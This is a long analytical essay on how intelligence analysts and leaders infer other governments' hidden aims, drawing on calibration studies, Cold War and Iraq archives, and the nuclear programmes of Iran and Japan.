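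Between 2015 and 2023, each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements the officials rated 90 percent likely were true only 58 percent of the time (57 percent in the detailed results). Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Among officials who used phrases instead of numbers, 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

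The officials did know something. They gave higher chances, on the whole, to statements that were true than to those that were false. Their overconfidence cancelled out most of the benefit. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between an estimate and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A 90 percent estimate scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If 57 percent of such statements are true, the average is

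0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.250. Being less certain about every statement would have improved the scores of 96 percent of them.

The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. To check that his phrasing had not caused this, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, some estimated the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the chances of the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent, and the total was above 100 percent for 244 of them.

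This error can affect judgments about hidden aims. An analyst who asks "Is this government preparing for advanced AI?" will probably find it easier to imagine how the answer could be yes than no. Another analyst who asks whether the government wants only jobs and secure supplies may become too confident that it does. Friedman recommends that analysts estimate the chances of several explanations together, so that raising one requires lowering another. Heuer's method of comparing competing hypotheses has the same advantage.

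Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not read this. About 91 percent of the improvement came from more cautious estimates.

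Two minutes of training by reading improved the officials' scores, but the trained officials still scored worse than 0.250. The training made them less sure of themselves but not much better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took the survey only once, so Friedman could not test whether the improvement lasted. The officials were students on a course at the time, and may have been more willing to accept criticism than officials busy at work.

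Quick survey answers may be worse than the judgements officials make after weeks of work. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, and cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were not confident enough. In Friedman's survey, by contrast, respondents were overconfident, and at least as much about forecasts as about current facts. Intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often decide without much analysis.

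An observer also cannot convert every 90 percent judgement about a hidden aim into 57 percent, because that figure depends on how difficult the questions were and how many of the statements were true. If hidden aims are rare, a confident claim to have found one might need to be discounted much more. An observer could calculate the right discount only from a record of earlier claims about hidden aims and how they turned out.

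### Invented states have no hidden aims

Country X in the 2017 survey had no real intentions, so the survey cannot show whether people who rated a costly threat 4.95 trusted it too much or too little. The experiments on Iran concerned a real government, but they measured changes in what Americans believed and had no independent record of what Iranian leaders wanted. Friedman's questions had correct answers, but almost all of them were about matters that someone could eventually look up.

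Quek's games came closest to testing whether costs track aims, because Quek knew each sender's resolve and could compare it with what the sender paid. Resolve and payment were related, as the theory predicted. But Quek had set the rewards so that resolved players gained more from paying than unresolved ones did. The result shows that people respond to such rewards, but not whether governments face similar ones. Unresolved players also lacked reasons to pay that a government might have, such as voters who want factory jobs or a car industry that is short of chips.

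Researchers could add an ordinary motive to the game. Suppose that resolved senders pay 80 percent of the time and unresolved senders 20 percent, so that a payment has a likelihood ratio of 4. The experimenter then privately offers half of the unresolved senders a bonus for paying, much as a chip factory offers a government jobs as well as chips. If those senders now also pay 80 percent of the time, unresolved senders as a whole pay 50 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.6. After seeing a payment, a receiver who began with even odds should raise the estimate of resolve to 80 percent in the first game but only to about 62 percent in the second. Receivers who knew about the bonuses and still went to 80 percent would be neglecting ordinary motives, as observers of governments are often said to do.

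In all the experiments on threats, the sender wants others to believe the threat. A further experiment could therefore reward some senders for hiding their resolve, which would put them in the position of a government with a hidden aim.

Even these games would test only how people read costly actions. The experimenter would decide how many senders had an innocent reason to pay and how much they gained from it, but an observer of a real case does not know those numbers.

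## Archival studies of leaders and intelligence services

Archives, unlike the experiments, concern real governments. The observers' papers show which evidence officials used and where they disagreed. The papers of the government they were watching may show what it wanted, but in most cases historians have only the observers' papers. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is a rare exception, because the US military and Iraqi dissidents seized millions of pages of the regime's records after the 2003 invasion.

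### Three theories of what observers look at

Yarhi-Milo used archives and interviews to test three theories of how officials infer an adversary's long-term intentions. The cases were Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as relations worsened from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1988.

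According to the capabilities thesis, officials judge an adversary's intentions by its armed forces, seeing a build-up as hostile and a reduction as reassuring. According to the behaviour thesis, they judge by other costly actions, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one, or signing an arms control treaty. A treaty helps to tell these theories apart because officials should change their minds when the adversary signs if behaviour matters, but only once the weapons are gone if capabilities matter.

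Yarhi-Milo's own theory, the selective attention thesis, predicts that observers will disagree about which signals are credible. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and their theories of how states behave. They also give great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of foreign leaders they have met, even though a leader can be friendly in conversation without giving anything up. Intelligence services rely on the evidence they know best, usually counts of weapons.

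Yarhi-Milo tested each theory by checking whether officials changed their minds when it predicted they would, and whether they cited the evidence it predicted they would.

| Thesis | Leaders | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Weak support: they rarely cited military strength as their main evidence | Good support: they relied mainly on military strength |
| Behaviour | Moderate support: they cited costly actions but disagreed about which ones mattered | Weak support: they rarely used such actions to judge long-term aims |
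| Selective attention | Strong support | Strong support |

*Summary and Implications*, a chapter of Yarhi-Milo's later book, adds a fourth theory, that observers rely on the adversary's military doctrine. Selective attention still explained the three cases best.

Yarhi-Milo did not test whether the assessments were correct, so the study can show that leaders trusted their personal impressions but not how often those impressions misled them.

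### How leaders read Germany and the Soviet Union

In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel the Somali army. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the Soviet Union had a larger plan. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought it was exploiting an opportunity, and Carter wavered between them. That February, Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military strength.

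The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, a very costly action, persuaded Carter that Soviet aims were expansionist, but Vance still thought it was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Carter also took the invasion personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they understood each other, so he found Brezhnev's justification insulting.

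The documents show that the cost of the invasion did not settle the two men's disagreement over whether the Soviet Union was worried about its border or wanted to expand. This disagreement does not prove that either man reasoned badly, because two people can assign different likelihood ratios to the same action, as with Americans' views of the Iran agreement. Vance could have thought that a Soviet Union worried about its border was almost as likely to invade as one that wanted to expand.

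British officials sometimes relied on evidence that Germany could provide without giving anything up. By mid-1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, had concluded that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe. Vansittart relied partly on Hitler's writings and on German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain relied on private conversations. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon".

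Both men used words as evidence, but the two sets of words served different purposes. Hitler gave Chamberlain assurances to influence British policy. German teaching and broadcasts had to prepare Germans for what the regime wanted them to do, so they were closer to what Jervis calls an index than to a signal.

In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it went back on the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. As a test of German aims, this came too late to be useful, because Germany renounced the agreement only in April 1939, six weeks after its troops had occupied Prague.

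### Intelligence services and the counting of weapons

The British Chiefs of Staff inferred Germany's intentions from its readiness for war. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but it went to war in September 1939. The Chiefs' attention to weapons may partly reflect a division of labour, since the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence.

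American intelligence agencies reasoned similarly about the Soviet Union. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Soviet policy to be more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in some of their estimates. Analysts predicted how many weapons the Soviet Union would build based on assumptions about its intentions, then used those predictions to infer its intentions.

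### Team B and the cost of Soviet arms

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, allowed a group of outside experts to examine the government's intelligence on Soviet strategic aims and write a rival assessment. The group, known as Team B, was led by the historian Richard Pipes. It argued that government analysts had focused too much on counting weapons and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It based this conclusion on Soviet doctrine, spending on missiles and air defence, and a large civil defence programme.

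Like the bomb shelters in Quek's example, these preparations would also have made sense for a government that feared an attack. They were stronger evidence that Soviet leaders took nuclear war seriously than that those leaders believed they could win one.

The cost was also easy to misread. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. Most of the increase came from revised price estimates, because Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the agency had believed. The Soviet Union had not built twice as many weapons. The higher figure could indicate greater determination only if Soviet leaders had known the true cost and chosen to bear it.

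Team B even used a lack of evidence to support its case. It had no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that one might exist.

Later evidence supported part of Team B's argument by showing that the Soviet military had made serious plans for fighting a nuclear war and did not think about deterrence exactly as American strategists did. In 1977 Brzezinski also told Carter that Soviet programmes were moving beyond what deterrence needed, towards something like a "war-fighting capability". But he added that the US government did not know why, a caution missing from Team B's conclusion.

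The evidence did not support Team B's picture of a confident state steadily preparing for victory. According to a 1978 American estimate cited by Yarhi-Milo, the Soviet Union still had a poor ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, despite its large investment. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had been growing more slowly since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Team B had predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number.

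After the Cold War, former Soviet officials told American interviewers that their leaders had considered nuclear war a catastrophe to be avoided. They also described arms industries powerful enough to produce weapons the armed forces had not requested. Officials may remember their own side too favourably, but this account fits Allison's organisational explanation of Soviet missile defence. Armies plan for wars their governments hope never to fight, so even a genuine war plan is weak evidence that leaders want the war.

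### Soviet concessions in the late 1980s

After Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, observers had to decide whether his concessions and reforms showed that Soviet aims had changed. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In February 1988 he publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and that summer he proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary. In December he announced a large unilateral cut in Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe.

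President Reagan had regarded the Soviet Union as expansionist until mid-1987. By the Moscow summit in May 1988 he was saying that his description of it as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Secretary of State George Shultz also changed his mind. Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defence until 1987, never did, and wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. (Weinberger's private papers are still classified, so Yarhi-Milo had to rely on his memoirs and interviews.)

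Until mid-1989, American intelligence estimates described Gorbachev's policy as tactical. On this view, he wanted a pause in the arms race so that the Soviet Union could rebuild its economy and compete again later. An estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 still described the intentions of the Soviet-led alliance as hostile.

The agencies' explanation, that the Soviet leader wanted to rebuild and then resume the contest, fit some of the evidence. Such a leader would also have welcomed arms control, so the missile treaty was only modest evidence against this explanation. It fit the political reforms less well, because competitive elections and an independent judiciary would threaten the party's control at home, which he would need later. Leaving Afghanistan also weakened the principle that Moscow never gave up a communist government it had defended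 with force. A leader who was only buying time would have been much less likely to take all these steps.

Events largely supported Reagan and Shultz's view. In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, although a government pursuing the old aims would have had strong reasons to intervene. Economic weakness influenced his choices, but that is compatible with a real change of aims.

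Reagan judged Gorbachev correctly, but he repeatedly cited his personal impressions of the Soviet leader, whom he met at four summits and came to consider a friend. Chamberlain had trusted Hitler on similar grounds, with disastrous results, so such impressions do not distinguish well between sincere leaders and good actors.

More usefully, Reagan also gave Gorbachev specific requests, including lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits. Granting the permits was a small concession, but Reagan had chosen the test, so Gorbachev could not simply offer whichever gesture was most convenient. Shultz could check Soviet promises in a similar way. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told him that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the withdrawal began the following spring.

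### Iraq: what did Saddam Hussein's sacrifice show?

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and kept it under severe economic sanctions. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. Observers reasoned that if full cooperation would have ended the sanctions, Saddam Hussein must have been hiding something worth more to him than the trade Iraq was losing. As the threat of an American invasion grew, he appeared to be sacrificing even more, and the inference seemed stronger.

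It was wrong. Duelfer (2010), who had led the search, wrote that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of these weapons when American forces occupied Baghdad in April 2003. *Regime Strategic Intent* (Iraq Survey Group, 2004), the official report's volume on Saddam's aims, concludes that Iraq's capability was essentially destroyed in 1991. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) describes how Iraq first hid some weapons, then destroyed them secretly without keeping records, and so could not prove its claims when it later told the truth.

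Observers had misjudged both what Saddam was losing by defying the inspectors and what he could have gained by cooperating. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, ending the sanctions was his main goal throughout. A UN programme that began in late 1996 rescued the economy by letting Iraq sell oil to buy food, and the regime diverted some of the money. By the end of 1999 the sanctions were close to collapse in practice. Iraq's losses from defying the inspectors had fallen a good deal by the time observers treated them as proof.

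Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq could also expect sanctions to continue whether it revealed more or denied everything. Each admission about the past gave inspectors another reason to distrust Iraq. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

Saddam had other reasons to obstruct inspections. Iraq had given the job of hiding its weapons to the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from coups. The inspectors wanted to investigate how the weapons had been hidden, which meant investigating the organisation. Helfont points out that American intelligence had penetrated the inspections while the United States was trying to remove Saddam, so full openness could have exposed his defences against a coup.

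Fear within the regime caused further obstruction. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, reports that Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared he would find out. Officials also worried that documents about chemical attacks on Iran could be used in lawsuits. By late 2002, according to the post-war research Jervis cites, Saddam had convinced himself that the United States would not attack.

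Scholars disagree about whether Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons. Jervis accepts the common view that he did. Helfont replies that nobody has found evidence of this strategy in the captured records, and that the Iraqi general who described it as "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told the leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". He may have had such a strategy without writing it down, but Helfont's evidence makes it look doubtful, and the other motives can explain the obstruction without it.

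Analysts had neglected how likely Saddam was to obstruct inspections even if he had no weapons. The figures below are illustrative, since no agency is known to have written down its own.

| | Chance of obstruction if Iraq had weapons | Chance of obstruction if it had none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts in effect assumed | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| After allowing for Saddam's other motives | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

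An analyst might already have put the chance that Iraq had weapons at 70 percent, because Iraq had used them in the 1980s and hidden some after 1991. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise this to 98 percent, but a ratio of 1.5 would raise it only to 78 percent. This agrees with Jervis's judgement that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. He thinks the most reasonable verdict before the war was that Iraq probably had active programmes.

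Even the 90 percent may be too high for the last months before the invasion. Jervis notes that Saddam's behaviour made his overthrow almost certain, which made little sense even if he did have weapons to hide. Jervis found that analysts did not appear to notice this. When a government seems to be accepting consequences that no plausible aim could justify, observers should suspect that they have misunderstood those consequences or what the government believes.

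Much of the supporting evidence had the same weakness. Iraq bought aluminium tubes through intermediaries, and most American agencies saw the secrecy as a sign that it wanted them for enriching uranium. The tubes were for rockets, but Iraq would have bought them secretly for either purpose, because UN rules also barred it from importing such tubes for ordinary weapons.

Analysts also treated opposite events as evidence for the same conclusion. One CIA memo took "years of fruitless searches" for biological weapons plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. When Saddam let inspectors return in late 2002, agencies suggested that he was confident they would find nothing. But if refusing inspections is evidence of hidden weapons, accepting them must be some evidence against hidden weapons. Analysts did not reassess their view when the inspectors found no weapons.

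Political pressure may have discouraged doubt, but Jervis does not think it was the main cause of the error, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had active programmes. He puts more weight on how plausible the conclusion seemed, given Saddam's past. The way the agencies divided the work also contributed. Weapons specialists supervised most of the estimates, and a smaller role went to analysts who knew Iraq's politics and were most likely to have asked whether Saddam was protecting himself from a coup.

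The observers were partly right. *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. He had no written plan, but his lieutenants understood the goal from their long association with him and his occasional remarks. This conclusion depends heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, so it is less secure than the finding that Iraq had no stockpiles. If it is right, Saddam had a hidden aim but no weapons and no programme to make them, and the invading governments had gone to war over the weapons.

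### Which cases scholars choose to study

People write more about surprise attacks and mistaken wars than about correct forecasts. There were four official investigations in the few years after Pearl Harbor. An agency's correct conclusion that a factory is an ordinary one will probably never be investigated.

Jervis warns that researchers cannot find the causes of failure by looking only at failures. Suppose that analysts agreed closely in 15 of 20 failures and in 60 of 80 successes. The rate would be 75 percent in both groups, so the agreement in the failures would not be evidence that groupthink caused them. Nor could an observer use agreement to judge whether the analysts were right. Jervis suspects that analysts do agree just as much in successes, though nobody has the numbers to check.

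Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge the reasoning. Jervis thinks it implausible that the Senate committee that condemned the analysis of Iraq would have written the same report if soldiers had found the weapons, even though the analysts' reasoning would have been no better or worse.

The American agencies that were wrong about Iraq's weapons correctly rejected claims that Saddam had helped to carry out the attacks of 11 September 2001, despite pressure from the Bush administration. They doubted that he had a close partnership with al-Qaeda partly because it did not fit their understanding of his interests. (Helfont describes Iraqi contacts with Osama bin Laden in the mid-1990s, but these seem to have lapsed.) Relying on what seemed plausible therefore led the agencies to a correct judgement about terrorism and, at the same time, a false one about weapons.

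The available archives are also a biased sample. Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals, because there was too little material from authoritarian governments about how they judged others. Historians can read Saddam's records because he lost a war. They know much less about governments that stayed in power and kept their records secret, which may include those that hid their aims most successfully.

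## Nuclear programmes: the record of detecting a hidden technological aim

Most hidden aims never become known, but nuclear ones often do. A government that builds a bomb usually tests it, and South Africa and Libya gave up their programmes and then opened them to inspectors. Researchers can therefore count how often observers were right and how often they inferred an aim that did not exist.

Like AI, nuclear technology is expensive and has both civilian and military uses. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and bombs typically use about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Plutonium, which reprocessing plants extract from used reactor fuel, can also go into either new fuel or bombs. A government that wants a bomb can therefore build most of what it needs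 while saying it wants electricity.

### How American estimates stopped raising false alarms

Between 1957 and 1966, US intelligence agencies produced seven joint estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) compared 199 judgements in these estimates with what the countries did. Miller counted a judgement as correct if it gave more than even odds to something that happened in the period it covered, usually ten years, or less than even odds to something that did not. Miller left out another 54 judgements because words such as "could" and "might" made them too vague to be proved wrong.

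About 78 percent of the judgements were correct overall, but accuracy rose sharply, from 39 percent in the 1957 estimate to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives enough detail to work out what changed. In the table, an alarm is a judgement that a country wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
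| Alarms that were correct | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Reassuring judgements that were correct | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
| Chance of an alarm when the aim was real | 78% | 77% |
| Chance of an alarm when it was not | 72% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 1.1 | 9.6 |

In the 1950s the agencies raised an alarm about nearly every country they assessed, so an alarm was almost worthless as evidence. In the 1960s they were no better at detecting real aims, but they no longer reported aims that did not exist. The ratios are rough because many judgements concerned the same few countries, including 20 each for West Germany and Japan.

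The early estimates were also overconfident. Of 14 judgements stated as certain in 1957 and 1958, only 6 were correct, a worse record than that of the officials in Friedman's survey. From 1960 on, 29 of 31 such judgements were correct.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. The appendix tests several other explanations. President Kennedy's interest in the subject cannot explain the change, because accuracy had risen before he took office. New spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved. Vague language did not become more common, so the analysts were not just avoiding risky predictions. Ruling out these explanations is indirect evidence of learning, but the reasoning in the estimates also improved. By 1960 the analysts had begun to consider why a country that could build a bomb might choose not to, and they noted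 that fear of the Soviet reaction and opposition at home would hold West Germany back.

Most of these countries were American allies or neutrals, and they made their decisions before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave governments a stronger reason to hide a weapons programme. A similar estimate from 1974 was still right 89 percent of the time, so secrecy did not immediately undo the improvement. Expertise also seems to help over longer periods. *Long range subjective probability*, an analysis of expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997, found that specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than generalists did, but not border changes.

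Some questions about a country's nuclear aims did not yet have an answer. The appendix quotes the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson, who thought that not even the Indian government could have said at the time whether India would one day build a bomb. Photographs of India's reactors were therefore of little use in predicting whether it would.

### The case that Iran's programme makes no economic sense

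Many observers have tried to infer a weapons aim directly from cost, and Iran is their main example. Iran has one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies the fuel. Fuelling a reactor like Bushehr's takes about 100,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment, each year. Shortly before the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran was running roughly 10,000 centrifuges of an old design, each providing less than one unit a year, so they would have needed more than ten years to enrich one year's fuel.

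One argument that Iran wanted a bomb is that no government would otherwise pay so much for so little fuel. Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour estimated in 2013 that the nuclear programme had cost Iran more than $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment. Iran could have bought a year's enrichment for $15 million at $150 a unit, about the world price in 2010.

The arithmetic is sound, but most of the $100 billion is the cost of sanctions, which other governments imposed because they already suspected that Iran wanted nuclear weapons. Using that cost as evidence of a weapons aim is therefore partly circular. Iran's leaders also had no reason to expect so large a cost when they secretly bought their first centrifuge parts and designs in the late 1980s. Their later decision to continue is better evidence, because by then they knew the cost.

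Iran also has a reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent a billion dollars to Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and bought a right to part of its output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran received no enriched uranium from the plant. A government with that experience might pay a good deal to make its own fuel. But Iran's known uranium deposits are too small to supply a large group of reactors for long, so enrichment would leave it dependent on imported uranium instead of imported fuel.

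Judgements about whether nuclear power makes economic sense for Iran have also depended on who governed the country. In the 1970s the Ford administration accepted the Shah's argument that nuclear power would free Iranian oil for export. Many Americans later dismissed the same argument as absurd for a country with so much oil and gas.

### Japan's plant at Rokkasho

Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant in northern Japan, is also a poor investment. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. In August 2024 the owner postponed completion for the 27th time, and by then the construction cost had grown to about four times the first estimate. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission calculated in 2004 that reprocessing used fuel would cost 1.6 yen per kilowatt-hour of electricity, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 yen for burying it.

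The plant could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, although Japan already owns about 45 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so Japan's stock could make more than 5,000. Chinese officials sometimes say this looks suspicious. Few Western observers agree, but the argument that a loss-making plant proves a weapons aim in Iran would apply equally to Japan.

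Bureaucratic momentum explains much of Japan's persistence with reprocessing. The prefecture around Rokkasho accepted used fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If the project failed, power companies would have to take the fuel back, and reactors would have to shut down as their storage pools filled. The commission estimated that abandoning reprocessing would add 0.9 to 1.5 yen per kilowatt-hour, bringing the cost of burying the fuel to at least 1.8 yen. Finishing the plant was therefore cheaper, even if Japan should perhaps never have started it. An observer who compares the plant only with burying the fuel from the start will overestimate how much its owners must want it.

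The value of prestige is harder to estimate, but Iran's government has clearly sought it. In 2007 it put an atomic symbol on a banknote, and it celebrates a national day of nuclear technology. This motive fits a public programme better than a secret one, because a plant can bring prestige only if people know about it. Leaders who have told voters for years that enrichment is a national right also suffer politically if they stop, whatever they wanted at first.

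Japan may also have wanted to keep open the option of making nuclear weapons. An internal Foreign Ministry paper of 1969 recommended that Japan not acquire them for the time being, but keep the economic and technical ability to make them. Nobody has shown that such a hidden aim influenced the decision to build Rokkasho more than twenty years later, and electricity policy alone can explain that decision.

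Nuclear programmes cannot be divided simply into peaceful and military ones, because some governments want only the option of building a bomb. Suppose an observer gives a 10 percent chance that a government is building a bomb, a 20 percent chance that it wants the option and a 70 percent chance that it wants neither. Governments in the first two groups build an uneconomic fuel plant 60 percent of the time, and those in the third group do so 15 percent of the time, for prestige, energy independence or because they cannot stop the project. After seeing such a plant, the observer should raise the chance of a bomb to 21 percent and the chance of an option to 42 percent. The plant is evidence that the government wants at least the option, but it does not distinguish a government that has decided to build a bomb from one that only wants to be able to.

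In other work, Miller found that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is overstated, so civilian nuclear programmes in general are weaker evidence of a weapons aim than many people assume. An energy programme adds to a state's technical ability, but it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

### Iran after two wars

In April 2021, days after an explosion damaged its plant at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran did not need uranium at this level for its power station, so the stock was much better evidence against a purely civilian aim than the programme's losses were. But Iran may have wanted only the option of building a bomb, or something to trade in the sanctions talks then under way. As late as March 2025,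 American intelligence agencies said that Iran was not building a weapon.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the preceding quarter were at Bushehr, which the bombing had not damaged.

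Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum in June, and sixty days of talks on the nuclear programme and sanctions ended in August without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the memorandum called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return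 for a waiver of sanctions, but not a permanent end to them. In October Iran's atomic energy chief told reporters that the country would not give up enrichment, according to Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster. In early December the foreign minister said that Iran was ready for either talks or another war.

Iran has now endured two wars without abandoning enrichment, but that does not establish what it wants. A government would keep inspectors out if it was moving its uranium towards a bomb, but also if it feared their reports would help its enemies choose targets, or if it hoped to exchange access for sanctions relief. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors misled observers for similar reasons. The attacks may also have changed Iran's aim. Leaders who in 2024 wanted only the option of building a weapon might have concluded by 2026 that they needed the weapon itself, so evidence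 about what they wanted before the wars is a poor guide to what they want now.

Iran's willingness to dilute its uranium would be better evidence of its aims than its willingness to bear further losses. If Iran wanted only electricity, it would give up nothing useful by diluting uranium that its reactor cannot burn. If it wanted a bargaining chip, it would agree in return for sufficient concessions, and if it wanted a bomb, it would resist almost any offer. The failure of the talks in August is only weak evidence of resistance, because it also depended on what the United States offered.

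### Evidence that only a weapons programme would leave

Some evidence of Iran's aim was much better than cost because a civilian programme would have had little reason to produce it. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed an enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but about the right number for making weapons material. If each centrifuge did one unit of enrichment work a year, they would have needed over thirty years to enrich one year's fuel for the Bushehr power reactor. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 units, which they could have done in less than two years.

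Iran said that Fordow was a backup in case somebody bombed its main plant. That fear proved justified, so Fordow's secrecy and its location inside a mountain did not by themselves prove a hidden aim. But the explanation fits the plant's location better than its size, because a backup that small could not have kept a power station running.

Research on the weapon itself is harder to explain away. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities took place later. They included computer modelling of nuclear explosions and work on detonators that fire with great precision. The agency found no sign that the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. Iran pointed out that such detonators have conventional uses, but few conventional users would also need to model a nuclear explosion,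 so each activity made an innocent explanation of the others less likely.

A government's purchases can reveal a hidden aim when it has no civilian use for the goods. Libya had no nuclear power station, but it ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. A similar order from Japan, which has dozens of reactors, would have been much weaker evidence of such an aim.

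The same reasoning applies to a building that Israel bombed in the Syrian desert in 2007. American officials later said it had contained a reactor that had no power lines and was unsuited to producing electricity. Syria, which had not declared the reactor, cleared away the ruins and denied it had existed. Even so, American intelligence agencies expressed only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. They may have been too cautious, since a secret reactor without power lines is hard to explain any other way.

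Iran and Japan look alike if an observer considers only the economics, but not if the observer considers these other clues:

| | Iran's enrichment | Japan's reprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Makes economic sense as a source of fuel | No | No |
| Government declared the main plants before others exposed them | No | Yes |
| Work on weapon design | Yes, mostly before 2004 | None known since 1945 |
| Secret purchases from smugglers | Yes | None known |
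| Inspectors have access | Not to the bombed sites since June 2025 | Yes, continuously |

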